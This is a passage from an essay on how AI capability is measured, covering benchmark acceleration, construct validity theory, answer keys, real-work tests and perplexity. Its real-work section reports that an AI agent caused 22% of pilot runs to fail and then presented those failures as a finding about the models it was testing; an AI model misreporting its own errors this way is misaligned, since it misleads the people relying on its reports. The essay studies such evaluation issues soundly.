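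The evidence for a break in the trend is weaker than the evidence for the trend. Ho and colleagues tested their method for detecting breaks on simulated data in which progress never sped up, and it falsely detected an acceleration 38% of the time. The early part of the index is also uncertain. In the data behind Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, GPT-4's score is 125.8, with an interval from 114.6 to 132.7. That 18-point range equals more than two years of progress at the earlier rate.

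Both measures may share an artefact, because each combines easier tests with harder ones. The index combines older benchmarks with many from 2024 onwards, which concentrate on maths, coding and multi-step problems. The newer benchmarks also separate models more sharply, with slopes about 1.5 times as steep on average. METR's easiest tasks, about a quarter of the total, are mostly single steps of software work, while most of the rest are longer jobs. The best models moved from the easiest tasks to the rest at about the time their time horizons began to grow faster.

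Longer tasks can turn steady progress into a sudden rise in scores. If a model's chance of getting each step right improves from 95% to 97%, its score rises by two points on single-step tasks, but from 36% to 54% on tasks that need 20 correct steps in a row. The fit for the index estimates each benchmark's slope and should correct for this, but only if all the benchmarks follow the same curve. METR's fit is more vulnerable to this distortion because it uses a single slope for a model's results on both short and long tasks.

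The change in subject matter could have a similar effect. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, arrived in September 2024 with OpenAI's o1-preview. If new benchmarks test mainly what these models are good at, what the index measures as general capability shifts towards their strengths just as they appear. The two measures would then show an acceleration for the same reason, so their agreement would not be independent support. But the shift need not be a mistake. If multi-step problems matter more for advanced work, a measure that shifts towards them may reflect what people care about.

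Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested four measures: the index, time horizons, a maths index and an index based on WeirdML V2, a benchmark of unusual machine learning tasks. The team fitted eight kinds of curve to each measure's earlier data and checked how well each curve predicted later results. For the first three measures, separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models worked best, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast. This result held when the team filled in a value for every day between releases, so it did not depend on how often companies released models.

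This makes it unlikely that the acceleration is just noise or a side effect of more frequent releases. It is weaker evidence against a shared artefact, because the maths index, like the main index, combines older and newer benchmarks, and one of them, FrontierMath, is in both.

WeirdML V2 is the most interesting of the four because it is a single benchmark, with no join between an old test and a new one. It showed no acceleration, as the artefact explanation predicts. But Epoch AI has another explanation that fits equally well. WeirdML allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that companies have not trained models for. It also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a real acceleration might not have shown up. Epoch adds that its other three measures cover mostly programming and maths, where companies can check answers automatically and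 train models on the results, so progress elsewhere may not have sped up as much.

A separate analysis casts doubt on the time horizon result. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fitted four growth curves, some accelerating and some not, to METR's results up to GPT-5.2. All four fitted equally well, but their forecasts differ greatly. With steady exponential growth, time horizons reach 125 years between mid-2031 and late 2033, compared with mid-2028 to early 2032 for one of the accelerating curves.

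### Refits that could settle the dispute

Refitting the index with only benchmarks older than each model would exclude questions that designers had tailored to that model. Researchers could also use a set of benchmarks with similar slopes that spans the break, or let a benchmark's slope differ between models released before the break and those released after. The acceleration would be much harder to dismiss if it survived all these refits. If it disappeared, that might be partly because dropping benchmarks leaves less data for detecting a break.

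*Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Álvarez and Barry, 2026) describes Epoch's new way of fitting the index, which gives better estimates of uncertainty and allows direct comparisons between models. This may help researchers estimate the probability that progress sped up at all.

Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, points to a problem with how the new version handles perfect scores. The logistic curve never reaches 100%, so a perfect score would imply infinite capability, and researchers have to replace it with a lower one. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, replacing it with 99% puts the model 4.6 units above the benchmark's difficulty, while 99.9% puts it 6.9 units above. Recent models are the most likely to get perfect scores on older benchmarks, so the choice of replacement could affect how fast progress appears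 to be.

Another option is to measure several abilities instead of using a single scale. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) estimates four abilities for each AI model, including work as an agent and fluid intelligence. If progress sped up on only one or two of them, this would support the view that the choice of benchmarks explains much of the acceleration in the overall index. But a statistical model with more abilities is harder to estimate reliably. Four of the ten runs converged on a second solution that placed the human comparison groups slightly differently and moved some forecasts by months or years.

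### Tests that a benchmark can fail

The nearest equivalent of Regnault's test is to rerun a benchmark on the same models with something changed that should not matter. Desai and colleagues came close to this when they compared their rankings with those of HELM, an earlier evaluation project at Stanford. HELM had shown the models worked examples before each question, and Desai and colleagues had not. The rankings correlated at 0.74 on average for ten benchmarks, but at only 0.25 for the four that Desai and colleagues later dropped because of formatting problems. This is only a hint of what such a test could do, because the two projects had just three models in common. Even a test of this kind needs interpreting, since some models may really depend on examples more than others.

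The relabelling test can also count against a benchmark, as it did for BBQ. It doesn't require knowing the true values of bias or reasoning, but it does assume that most of the benchmarks under each label measure what the label says. If most reasoning benchmarks actually measured knowledge, the test would favour a new benchmark that also measured knowledge and count against one that measured reasoning.

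Designers can make correlation with older benchmarks a harder test by calculating it only for models released within a few months of one another, since ranking new models above old ones is then not enough to produce a high figure. They should also include models that played no part in choosing the questions. Desai and colleagues have published all their models' answers, so the designers of a new benchmark could run it on some of the same models and repeat these tests at fairly low cost. The result would be most informative if they said beforehand which correlations they expected and what they would change if those predictions were wrong.

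## Defining a capability by its place in a theory

Benchmark designers need a theory to predict how their scores should relate to other scores. Thermometry eventually had such a theory. Once Kelvin had defined absolute temperature through ideal engines, people could calculate a gas thermometer's error. Nobody has a comparable theory of reasoning, but psychologists have long validated tests of abilities and traits with much weaker theories, and some researchers want to validate AI benchmarks the same way.

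### Cronbach and Meehl's network

Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, considered attributes such as anxiety, for which psychologists had no agreed standard to check a test against. They proposed that a construct gets its meaning from the laws in which it occurs, and called the set of laws a nomological network. Some laws connect constructs with one another, and others connect constructs with things people can observe. Without the second kind, no observation could count against the network.

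In an invented example, students' scores on a test correlate at 0.50 with how much their palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed an exam. The test might measure proneness to anxiety or academic ambition. If it measures anxiety, high scorers should also seem tense to their friends and think less clearly after electric shocks. If it measures ambition, scores should be related to social class and career aims. The scores correlate at 0.45 with friends' ratings of tenseness and at 0.55 with how much the shocks impair thinking, but hardly at all with class or career aims. Anxiety is therefore the better interpretation, although none of these observations is a standard for measuring anxiety.

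Cronbach and Meehl compared this with the way people came to trust the thermometer over touch, and thought the same had happened in intelligence testing. Psychologists first valued the Binet scale, an early intelligence test for children, because its results tended to agree with teachers' judgements. By 1955, if a child had an IQ of 135 and three teachers complained that the child was stupid, psychologists would ask what had misled the teachers. But the thermometer had stronger support, because it made other regularities clearer, such as the fixed melting points of materials, and physicists could later explain why mercury expands.

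### Reasoning as a worked example

In *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, the philosopher Timo Freiesleben argues that researchers should write down a nomological network before writing any benchmark questions. Otherwise they may test only the part of reasoning that is easiest to turn into puzzles.

Freiesleben takes his network from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human abilities, which has three levels. The lowest level contains narrow tasks, such as continuing a sequence of numbers, solving syllogisms and planning a series of steps. The middle level contains broad abilities, including reasoning, working memory (holding information in mind while using it) and processing speed. The top level is a general factor, which explains why people who are good at one thing tend to be good at others. In this network, reasoning is a weighted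 combination of certain tasks and should correlate with working memory. Freiesleben adds that reasoning should be unrelated to emotional intelligence.

Researchers next build a benchmark for each task. If the task is to continue number sequences, the questions should be a fair sample of such problems, and a second benchmark written by someone else for the same task should give similar results. If people will use the scores to choose a model for filling in tax forms, the scores should also predict how well models do that. Asking what follows 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13 would be a poor question, because these Fibonacci numbers are almost certainly in a language model's training data and the model could give the answer, 21, from memory.

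The third step is to combine the task scores into a reasoning score and correlate it with scores for other abilities across many models. This is a test of convergent and discriminant validity in which the theory predicts the correlations. The prediction about emotional intelligence would probably fail, because nearly all capability benchmarks correlate with one another. The EQ-Bench paper cites the benchmark's correlation with MMLU in its favour, but under Freiesleben's network a strong correlation between emotional intelligence and reasoning would be a sign that something is wrong.

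A test may still have some value after such a result. Cronbach and Meehl preferred to estimate how much of a test's variation comes from the construct. Suppose we define creativity as independent of knowledge, and a creativity test correlates at 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. Then at least 16% (0.40²) of the creativity test's reliable variation is irrelevant to creativity. If the creativity test also correlates at 0.60 with a laboratory task that requires creativity, we can tentatively say that at least 36% (0.60²) is relevant. The true share is probably between 36% and 84%.

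In the last step, researchers revise the benchmarks or the network where the two conflict. Freiesleben's example is a model that scores very high on reasoning and very low on working memory, as some studies have reported. One such model would not establish a conflict, since a positive correlation allows exceptions, but the same pattern across many models would.

### Borrowing a theory of human abilities

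Freiesleben starts with a theory about people for two reasons. The theory is well developed and strongly supported by evidence, and readers who hear that a model is good at reasoning will understand "reasoning" in its human sense. He accepts that the right network for language models may turn out to be different. The second reason is a good reason to test models against the human meaning of "reasoning", but it is not evidence that models' abilities are related to one another in the way people's are.

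In *Position*, Sühr, Dorner and colleagues object to inferring human traits from models' scores on tests designed for humans. They compare this to putting a heart rate monitor on a robot arm and concluding from a reading of 0 that the robot is dead.

Their technical argument concerns how a test question relates to a trait. They describe the answer to question i with the equation

Xᵢ = αᵢ + λᵢξ + εᵢ

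where ξ is the level of the trait, αᵢ is a baseline, λᵢ is how strongly the answer depends on the trait, and εᵢ is noise. Test makers estimate α and λ from a sample of people. Suppose that α is 1 and λ is 0.5 for some question. Ignoring noise, an answer of 3 then indicates a trait level of 4. If λ is only 0.1 for language models, the same answer indicates a level of 20, and if λ is zero, it indicates nothing about the trait. We can compare models with people only if the test works in the same way for both, which psychologists call measurement invariance.

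A model's average scores on a personality test can resemble human averages even if the model ignores the questions, so similar averages do not show that it answers as humans do. Suppose a model answers 4 to every question on a scale from 1 to 5. If half the questions are reverse-scored, testers convert those answers to 2, so the model's average is 3. In one human sample, the averages for different traits ranged from 2.89 to 3.66.

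Invariance can also fail between models. MMLU has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry, so extra training on law could raise a model's average considerably. Sühr and colleagues think it absurd to say that this would make the model more generally intelligent.

They recommend nomological networks too, and want researchers to look for traits that distinguish models from one another, some of which may have no human equivalent. Freiesleben warns against simply giving models standard intelligence tests, so the two positions differ mainly on where to start. A human theory seems a reasonable source of predictions as long as researchers are willing to give it up when the predictions fail.

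### The causal account

*The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) sets a simpler and stricter condition: a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. On this view, a network of correlations may be evidence that a test is valid, but fitting the network does not make it valid. *The end of construct validity* (Borsboom, Cramer and colleagues, 2009) uses the example of phlogiston, a substance that chemists once believed was released by burning. If a test only had to fit the accepted theory to be valid, a test for phlogiston could have been valid until chemists refuted the theory.

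Freiesleben replies that this requirement is too strong for language models, because it is unclear what it would mean for a model to possess reasoning as an internal attribute. A defender of the causal account could look to interpretability research, which studies how models work internally. But the findings Freiesleben cites, from 2022 to 2025, are about narrow things such as addition, the Golden Gate Bridge and facts about Paris, and are far from identifying a mechanism for reasoning.

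Later research might close that gap, but finding a mechanism inside one model would still not be enough. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden point out in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* that what explains differences between people need not operate within each person. Similarly, the amount of training might explain why some models reason better than others, even if each model solves different problems by different mechanisms. Interpretability researchers could identify the cause by finding something that varies between models and showing that altering it changes their scores on many reasoning tasks but not on tests of other abilities. They can at least attempt this with models, whereas with people it would usually be impossible or unethical.

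The best reply to Freiesleben comes from *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do* (Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues, 2026), which treats a capability as a disposition, like the fragility of a glass. We can measure fragility by striking glasses with increasing force, without knowing why glass breaks. Similarly, evaluators can keep a model fixed, give it sums with more and more digits, and record how its chance of success falls. This shows that the number of digits affects success whatever is happening inside the model, so the reply does not need interpretability.

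Evaluators have to decide what makes a task difficult before they test the model. If difficulty means whatever models fail at, it is circular to say that a model failed because the task was difficult. Voudouris and colleagues illustrate the problem with someone who dips eight improvised indicators into a cup of tea, including a piece of chocolate and two people's hands. Five react, so the person records the tea's temperature as 62.5%. Hotter tea would score higher, but the score also depends on which indicators happened to be available.

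This approach makes causal claims about models testable, but it doesn't fully meet Borsboom's condition. The experiment varies the task, whereas he requires differences in the attribute to cause differences in scores. It also shows only how longer sums affect a model's performance. To call the result a measure of reasoning, researchers have to connect it with performance on other tasks, which requires something like a network.

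### The argument-based account

The educational researchers Samuel Messick and Michael Kane argued instead that validity belongs to the conclusions people draw from a score and the uses they make of it, and that each conclusion or use needs its own supporting argument. Freiesleben objects that this makes validity very broad, since it then includes even the ethics of using a test, and that it gives little help in working out what reasoning is. He notes that Kane himself thought claims about theoretical constructs typically need a network.

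A defender can reply that many users don't need to know what reasoning is. A firm that wants a model to fill in tax forms needs to know whether models with higher scores make fewer mistakes on them, and it can check. This reply is convincing for uses that people can test directly, but less so when they want to predict how a model will do at work that nobody has tried it on, which is often why they talk about reasoning. *Measurement to Meaning*, by Salaudeen and colleagues, combines the two accounts by requiring a network only when the claim is about a construct.

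### When a prediction fails

Suppose reasoning and emotional intelligence correlate at 0.64 across a group of models, although the network implies that they should be unrelated. Either test could be flawed, or the network could be wrong about language models. This is the Duhem–Quine problem. Duhem argued that experiments test hypotheses only in groups, and the American philosopher W. V. O. Quine added that people can keep any belief if they change enough of the others.

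Freiesleben accepts that there is no simple solution, but suggests that researchers should often doubt the benchmark first because benchmark design is still immature. This is a sensible first guess, but if researchers always blamed the benchmark, no result could count against the network.

Revising the network can also be too easy. Sühr and colleagues warn that benchmarks may agree because they all reflect the computing power used in training. If our two tests each correlated at 0.8 with training compute, they would correlate with each other at about 0.64 (0.8 × 0.8), even if they had nothing else in common. A researcher could therefore amend the network to say that reasoning and emotional intelligence are unrelated among models with equal compute. The amended network would fit the data perfectly, but because she chose the amendment to fit those data, the fit would not independently support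 it.

Cronbach and Meehl required anyone who revises a test or the theory behind it to check the new version on fresh data. They thought the attitude "If my test disagrees with the theory, so much the worse for the theory" would lead to delusion unless the test developer went on to test a better theory. Fresh data are easy to collect for AI because companies release new models all the time. But many models are variants of a few others, as Sühr and colleagues note of the roughly 4,500 on one public leaderboard, so a new batch may only repeat the old result. Separately trained models would provide a better check.

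Cronbach and Meehl also advised that a failed prediction should count against the test if the theory already has a lot of varied evidence behind it, and against the theory if the test has the stronger record. When neither is well established, we learn only that the link between them is unreliable. Reasoning benchmarks are in this last position, since the evidence for the theory of human reasoning comes from people rather than AI systems.

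Changing the theoretical network also changes what the word means. If one psychologist uses "aggressiveness" for open attacks on others and another includes repressed hostility, the same evidence can convince the first that a test is invalid and the second that it is valid. Two AI companies that place "reasoning" in different theoretical networks could disagree about a reasoning test in the same way.

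Even a network that passed its tests would do less for AI than Kelvin's theory did for thermometry. Kelvin's theory connected temperature with mechanical work, which people can measure by lifting weights. Freiesleben's example mostly connects test scores with other test scores, and it implies only whether two abilities correlate. Such a network could help show that a benchmark measures reasoning, but it would not determine the link function or show that two gaps in capability are equal.

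### Theories that designers leave unstated

Alexandrova and Haybron (2016), in *Is Construct Validation Valid?*, examine how researchers validate questionnaires about well-being. They think the underlying logic is sound, and compare it with Chang's account of temperature. But they object that researchers in practice avoid theory and accept any measure whose correlations look plausible. If one measure indicated that relationships matter more to well-being than money does, and another indicated the reverse, both could pass, because each pattern agrees with something people commonly believe.

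Their main example is PANAS, a popular 20-item mood questionnaire. It asks whether people feel attentive, alert and strong, but not whether they feel joyful, sad or anxious. Its developers began with a long list of English mood words and used statistics to remove those that added little. The result depends on English vocabulary and the everyday psychology behind it, rather than on a theory of which feelings matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as a reliance on respondents' folk beliefs.

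The same could easily happen with AI benchmarks, where almost all scores correlate with each other and most people have some idea of what reasoning is. In psychology, according to Schimmack's *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, few researchers test networks as Cronbach and Meehl recommended, so nobody knows whether many popular measures are valid. Freiesleben hopes that AI researchers can do better because running another benchmark on the same model is much easier than bringing the same people back for more tests. More benchmarks would give them more data, but they would still need a theory to predict the results.

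Kalaitzidis (2026) argues in *The Evaluation Trap* that benchmark designers always rely on a theory, whether or not they state it, because their choice of tasks and scoring assumes something about what the capability is. Companies then build models that score well, and people start to think of the capability as whatever those models can do. Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less useful once people aim for it, usually assumes that the thing being measured stays the same. Kalaitzidis thinks that people's idea of the capability shifts towards what the benchmark measures, which makes the benchmark seem valid.

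Kalaitzidis applies this to a 2026 proposal by Emmanuel Dupoux, Yann LeCun and Jitendra Malik for AI systems that keep learning on their own after release. They suggest counting how many attempts a system needs to learn a new task and comparing that with the number people need. Kalaitzidis objects that a system might do well because of its earlier training, without learning much from feedback during the test. He would interrupt the feedback to see whether the system still improves.

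That is a good test, because learning from feedback is part of what the proposal promises. Kalaitzidis's general rule, to reject any benchmark that a system can pass without the intended mechanism, is harder to accept. Someone who wants to know whether a model can solve unfamiliar logic problems may not care how it solves them. Deciding which mechanism counts as reasoning also takes a theory, and the benchmark would then depend on that theory being right. Kalaitzidis says that people should reject his method if ordinary benchmarks predict behaviour in new conditions just as well. This is a fair condition, but his paper doesn't test it experimentally.

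### Predictions that could fail

Meehl later wrote that tests should put a theory in "grave danger", meaning that the prediction would probably fail if the theory were false. Predicting a positive correlation between reasoning and working memory puts Freiesleben's network in little danger. If both correlate at 0.8 with training compute, they will correlate at about 0.64 even if nothing else links them. A riskier prediction is that they will still correlate among models with equal compute. If the overall correlation were 0.80, the correlation after controlling for compute would be (0.80 − 0.64)/(1 − 0.64), or about 0.44. If the overall correlation were 0.64, the controlled correlation would be zero and the prediction would fail.

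Researchers can also use a theory to predict which tasks will be harder. Voudouris and colleagues describe memory experiments in which people try to remember a list of items despite distractions. The theory implies that when the distractions are the list items themselves, people will remember less if those items appear in a different order from the list. An AI researcher could use a theory of working memory to make similar predictions about reasoning problems. If the versions predicted to be harder were no harder for any model, that would be evidence against the theory.

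Training offers another way to check a measure. Cronbach and Meehl noted that if coaching raises pupils' scores on an intelligence test but does not improve their schoolwork, the test is a poor measure of intellectual functioning. Researchers could train a copy of a model on number sequences and then give it syllogisms and planning problems. If only its sequence score rose, that score would no longer be good evidence of reasoning in models with similar training.

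Successful predictions are stronger evidence when they are about very different things. Cronbach and Meehl give the example of a personality scale developed with hospital patients diagnosed as psychopathic. People who knew the scale well correctly expected high scores from professional actors and from hunters who had carelessly shot someone. A simple description of the original patients would hardly have led anyone to expect both results. For a reasoning benchmark, an equally varied set of predictions might cover the effect of training, the kinds of mistakes models make and which changes to a problem make it harder.

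## Checks from outside the benchmarks

A theory of reasoning would mostly let researchers predict one benchmark score from another. Makers of early thermometers could also check their instruments in melting ice or boiling water, and they could see that ice was melting without a thermometer. Researchers who compare AI models would like a similar way to check a capability scale against something other than a benchmark score.

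### How boiling water became a fixed point

Chang's *Inventing Temperature* opens with the long search for fixed points for thermometers. Ice and boiling water were not obvious choices, and people also proposed the greatest heat of summer, the warmth of the human body and the melting of butter. Boiling water seemed little better at first. The London instrument maker George Adams marked two boiling points on one of his thermometers, one for water starting to boil and another, eight degrees Fahrenheit higher, for water boiling hard.

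The more closely people studied the boiling point of water, the more variation they found. It fell when the air pressure fell, and it also depended on the vessel. Gay-Lussac found that water boiled at about 101.2 °C in glass but at 100 °C in metal. De Luc shook a flask of water for four weeks to remove the dissolved air, and the water then reached about 112 °C before it boiled.

In 1777 a Royal Society committee led by Henry Cavendish and including De Luc recommended that instrument makers hang the thermometer in the steam above boiling water, at a stated air pressure, instead of dipping it in the water, because the temperature of the steam varied much less.

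This was seventy years before Regnault published his tests, so nobody yet knew which thermometer to trust. But the committee could find out whether the boiling point moves with any instrument that returns to the same mark in the same conditions. If mercury stands higher in water boiling in glass than in water boiling in metal, the heat of the water differs, whatever numbers are on the tube. If the tube itself had changed, its mark for melting ice would have moved as well. A barometer measures air pressure without any assumption about how liquids expand.

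Luck also helped. Steam can cool below the boiling point without condensing if it contains no dust, but Chang notes that ordinary conditions happened to supply the dust.

An anchor for AI capability measures would be an event that people can recognise without a benchmark and reproduce at will. Even a good anchor would leave much of the scale undecided, just as thermometers that agree at the freezing and boiling points of water can disagree at every temperature in between.

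### Answer keys

The correct answer to a physics problem does not depend on how any model scores, but someone has to work it out, and experts make mistakes.

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished problems from specialists in theoretical physics. Contributors often took a calculation from one of their recent papers and changed it so that nobody could look up or guess the new answer. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. Five AI agents (models equipped with tools) tried each problem once. With access to the web, GPT-6 Astra solved 49, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46, and the other three solved between 21 and 34.

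At first, Astra seemed to have failed several more. When the team went back to the experts, the experts found subtle errors in their own solutions. Once they corrected these, Astra's answers turned out to be right.

This was not circular, because the experts re-examined their calculations and found the mistakes instead of accepting Astra's answers because of its high score. If they had simply changed the key to match the best model's answers, its score would not have measured its capability.

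The correction may have been one-sided, though, because experts have much more reason to recheck a solution when a strong model disagrees with it than when the model agrees. If the solution and the model's answer shared the same mistake, the model would get credit for a wrong answer. Some contributors had used AI tools to solve their own problems, which makes shared mistakes a little more likely.

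Errors in an answer key matter most for the strongest models. If 5% of the answers in a key are wrong, a model that solves every problem scores 95%. On Epoch's logistic curve with a slope of 1, that score puts the model 2.9 units above the benchmark's difficulty, and no better model could get higher. A model that solves half the problems loses about 2.5 percentage points, which lowers it by a tenth of a unit.

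A sound answer key ensures that a score of 49 out of 50 means 49 solved problems, but it doesn't determine what the problems measure. Chandra and colleagues conclude that the best agents can match world experts at well-defined calculations, but point out that a physicist also has to find a question worth asking and turn it into a calculation. In their experience, current agents are poor at choosing interesting problems, although the study did not measure this.

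### Proofs that a computer checks

Answers in mathematics can be checked more strictly. A proof written in the language Lean consists of steps so small that a program can check each one. Chandra and colleagues report that AI agents have solved the "dying percolation conjecture", and they cite a guide to its proof in Lean. The conjecture concerns grids in two or more dimensions, where each link between neighbouring points is open with the same probability. The open links form an infinite cluster above a critical probability but not below it. The conjecture is that there is no infinite cluster at exactly the critical probability.

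This result involved no benchmark. To trust it, people have to trust the checking program and agree that the formal statement at the top expresses what mathematicians mean by the conjecture. They can read the statement and run other checkers without judging how capable the agents are, so the evidence that someone has proved the theorem is not circular at all.

A published proof is much weaker evidence about capability when the company does not report its failed attempts. Suppose one company tries a single famous problem and solves it, while another tries a hundred and solves one. Their success rates are 100% and 1%, but both can publish the same kind of proof, which does not record the failures.

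It also does not show how much people contributed, though other cases reduce this doubt. Chandra and colleagues list several more open problems that AI agents have solved, including the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow, and say that the people prompting the agents sometimes had no formal training in mathematics.

A fixed point has to be repeatable, as the boiling of water is, but a famous problem can test discovery only once. After a proof is published, the next model may learn it in training, and asking that model to prove the same theorem would then test its memory. Researchers could get a success rate by fixing a list of open problems in advance, running every model on all of them and reporting the failures, but that list would be a benchmark, and they would have to justify their choice of problems.

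### Predicting results on tasks nobody has tried

People usually want to know how a model will do on new tasks, so one way to check a measure is to test whether it predicts those results. A benchmark average predicts them poorly. DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8% on a set of competition maths problems, but we can't tell from that figure which problems it will miss, even when one is easy and another very hard.

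In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) tried to do better by rating the tasks first. They wrote 18 rubrics, each describing levels of demand from 0 to 5 and above. Eleven concern cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning, five concern areas of knowledge, and two concern how unusual and how long a task is. For example, a story in which Sally looks for her marble in the wrong place because Anne moved it while she was away might be rated 4 for understanding other minds but 0 for quantitative reasoning.

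A language model then applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks, producing nearly 290,000 ratings. The team compared these with people's ratings. They also ran 15 models on the questions, plotted how each model's success changed as each demand rose, and used the curves to derive a profile of 18 abilities for each model. A model with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales should fail a question with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0, because its second ability is too low.

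To make the predictions, Zhou and colleagues trained a separate program on the demand ratings and the models' results. They report that it beat programs that worked directly from the text of the questions, especially on tasks and benchmarks it had not seen. In a summary, Microsoft Research gives its accuracy as about 88% for GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. That figure needs a baseline, because if a model passes 80% of the questions, someone who always predicts success will be right 80% of the time.

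The method avoids one of the circularities in Epoch's index, which rates a benchmark as hard when capable models do badly on it. The method uses a rubric to set difficulty, so a model's measured abilities do not depend on which other models took the test. Voudouris and colleagues called for this when they said that evaluators should decide beforehand what makes a task difficult.

The names of the abilities have less evidence behind them than the predictions do. If we swapped the labels "logical reasoning" and "knowledge of history" on two of the rubrics, the program would predict just as well. Accurate predictions support the claim that the ratings contain useful information about the tasks, but we need other evidence that one of them measures reasoning. The "new" tasks also came from existing benchmarks, so they had clear questions and answers that a program could grade, while work outside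 a benchmark often has neither.

### Why one successful prediction may not support the next

How far we can generalise from a success depends partly on how we describe it. The philosopher Nelson Goodman showed this with the invented word "grue". An object is grue if it is green and first examined before a certain future date, or if it is blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, but the two descriptions imply different colours for emeralds first examined after that date.

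Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, applies this to benchmarks. Suppose a model correctly answers 90% of a set of legal questions, each supplied with the passages needed to answer it. We could say that the model is good at legal reasoning, or that it is good at answering legal questions when given the text. Both descriptions fit every score, but they predict different results when a lawyer asks for a memo and the model has to find the current law itself. Asking another thousand questions of the same kind would not help us choose between them.

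Reynolds calls an inference from observed cases to unobserved ones projectible if the evidence warrants it, and he insists that this applies to individual inferences, not to a benchmark as a whole. His main point is that two warranted inferences may not warrant a third that combines them. Suppose the benchmark shows that the model makes mistakes in 10% of its answers, and a separate study shows that lawyers catch 80% of mistakes in AI-written memos. Even if both studies are flawless, they don't warrant the conclusion that only 2% of the firm's memos (20% of 10%) will go out with a mistake, because the lawyers in the study may have been catching invented citations, which are easy to look up. If this model's mistakes are mostly subtle misreadings and lawyers catch only 20% of those, the figure is closer to 8%.

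He therefore recommends recording each study's system, population of cases, conditions, outcome and period, and comparing these whenever one study relies on another's conclusion. He cites vendors who advertised that the design of their legal research tools kept them free of invented material. A later evaluation found such material in the answers to more than 17% of queries.

No two studies are identical, so the comparison will often turn up differences, but it can't show which ones matter. Reynolds relies on background knowledge to decide that. We know that a misreading is harder to spot than an invented citation because we know how lawyers work. Our knowledge of this kind about AI models is still limited, and much of it comes from earlier benchmarks.

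### Results in real work

One way to avoid a long chain of inferences is to give models the work itself. Epoch AI did this with its own tasks, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and judged the results by the standard it applies to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reports that the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch would have rejected or sent back all of their work if an employee had submitted it.

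Astra's mistakes are more informative than the percentage. In a pilot experiment, Astra set the output limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. A benchmark that tested only its analysis of a finished design would not have revealed this.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models in November, including the two at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, and none met the employee standard. This result is compatible with the index, which ranks models without specifying the score at which a model can do a job, but it contradicts the view that a record score is a sign that the job is within reach. Epoch could test the ranking by checking whether the six models come in the same order on both measures, but with only six models, two unrelated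 orders would correlate at 0.77 or more about 5% of the time.

The standard for this work existed before the models did, and Epoch needed it for reasons unrelated to AI, so it is a better reference point than another set of exam questions. But the scores are based on a list of requirements written by Epoch's own staff, and some of these concern its house style. Hong and colleagues warn that a score of 65% does not mean that AI is 65% of the way to automating the work, since the models may have met the easier requirements.

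They also dropped the task of making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try. If that task had counted as a sixth category with a score of 100%, the average would have been about 71%. Removing tasks that models can do keeps the test useful for measuring what remains, but makes its average a poor guide to progress.

Epoch now partly automates those charts in its daily work. This may be better evidence than any score, because an organisation that hands over a task will notice when the results are bad. Such evidence is slow to arrive and hard to quantify. METR's developer trials showed that even the time AI saves is difficult to measure.

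### How well a model predicts text

Perplexity is a different kind of candidate because researchers can measure it without choosing tasks that require reasoning. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. To calculate perplexity, we take a text the model has not seen and find the probability p it gave each token, based on the tokens before it. The loss is the average of −ln p, and perplexity is e raised to the loss. If a model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the average loss is ln 4, or about 1.39, and the perplexity is 4. This is the same average uncertainty as a choice among four equally likely tokens.

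Loss has a unit and a true zero, which would mean perfect prediction. A lower loss on a text also means that the model can compress it into a smaller file. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that training better compressors drives most progress in AI. He proposed perplexity as a measure for comparing developers. He wants "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements", as quoted by Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. Developers would agree not to cross a limit until they had become better at understanding and monitoring their models.

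He also published the losses of 13 OpenAI models on a sample of the company's own code that it had kept out of training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed these figures for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Perplexity fell by about 2% a year in the first period and about 14% a year in the second.

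This looks like independent confirmation that AI progress has sped up, although the change comes more than a year later than the one in Epoch's index. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects an artefact in the data, and that OpenAI admits its sample of text is small. OpenAI also changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which can change the average loss per token even when the whole passage is predicted equally well. For example, a total loss of 1,000 averages 2.0 over 500 tokens and 2.5 over 400.

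Even perfect data would not show how much capability a fall in loss represents. Part of any text is unpredictable, so the loss has a floor, and nobody knows where it is. If the floor were 0.5, a fall from 0.9 to 0.8 would remove a quarter of the loss that a better model could avoid. If it were 0.7, the same fall would remove half. Loss is well defined, but no known law links it to capability. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

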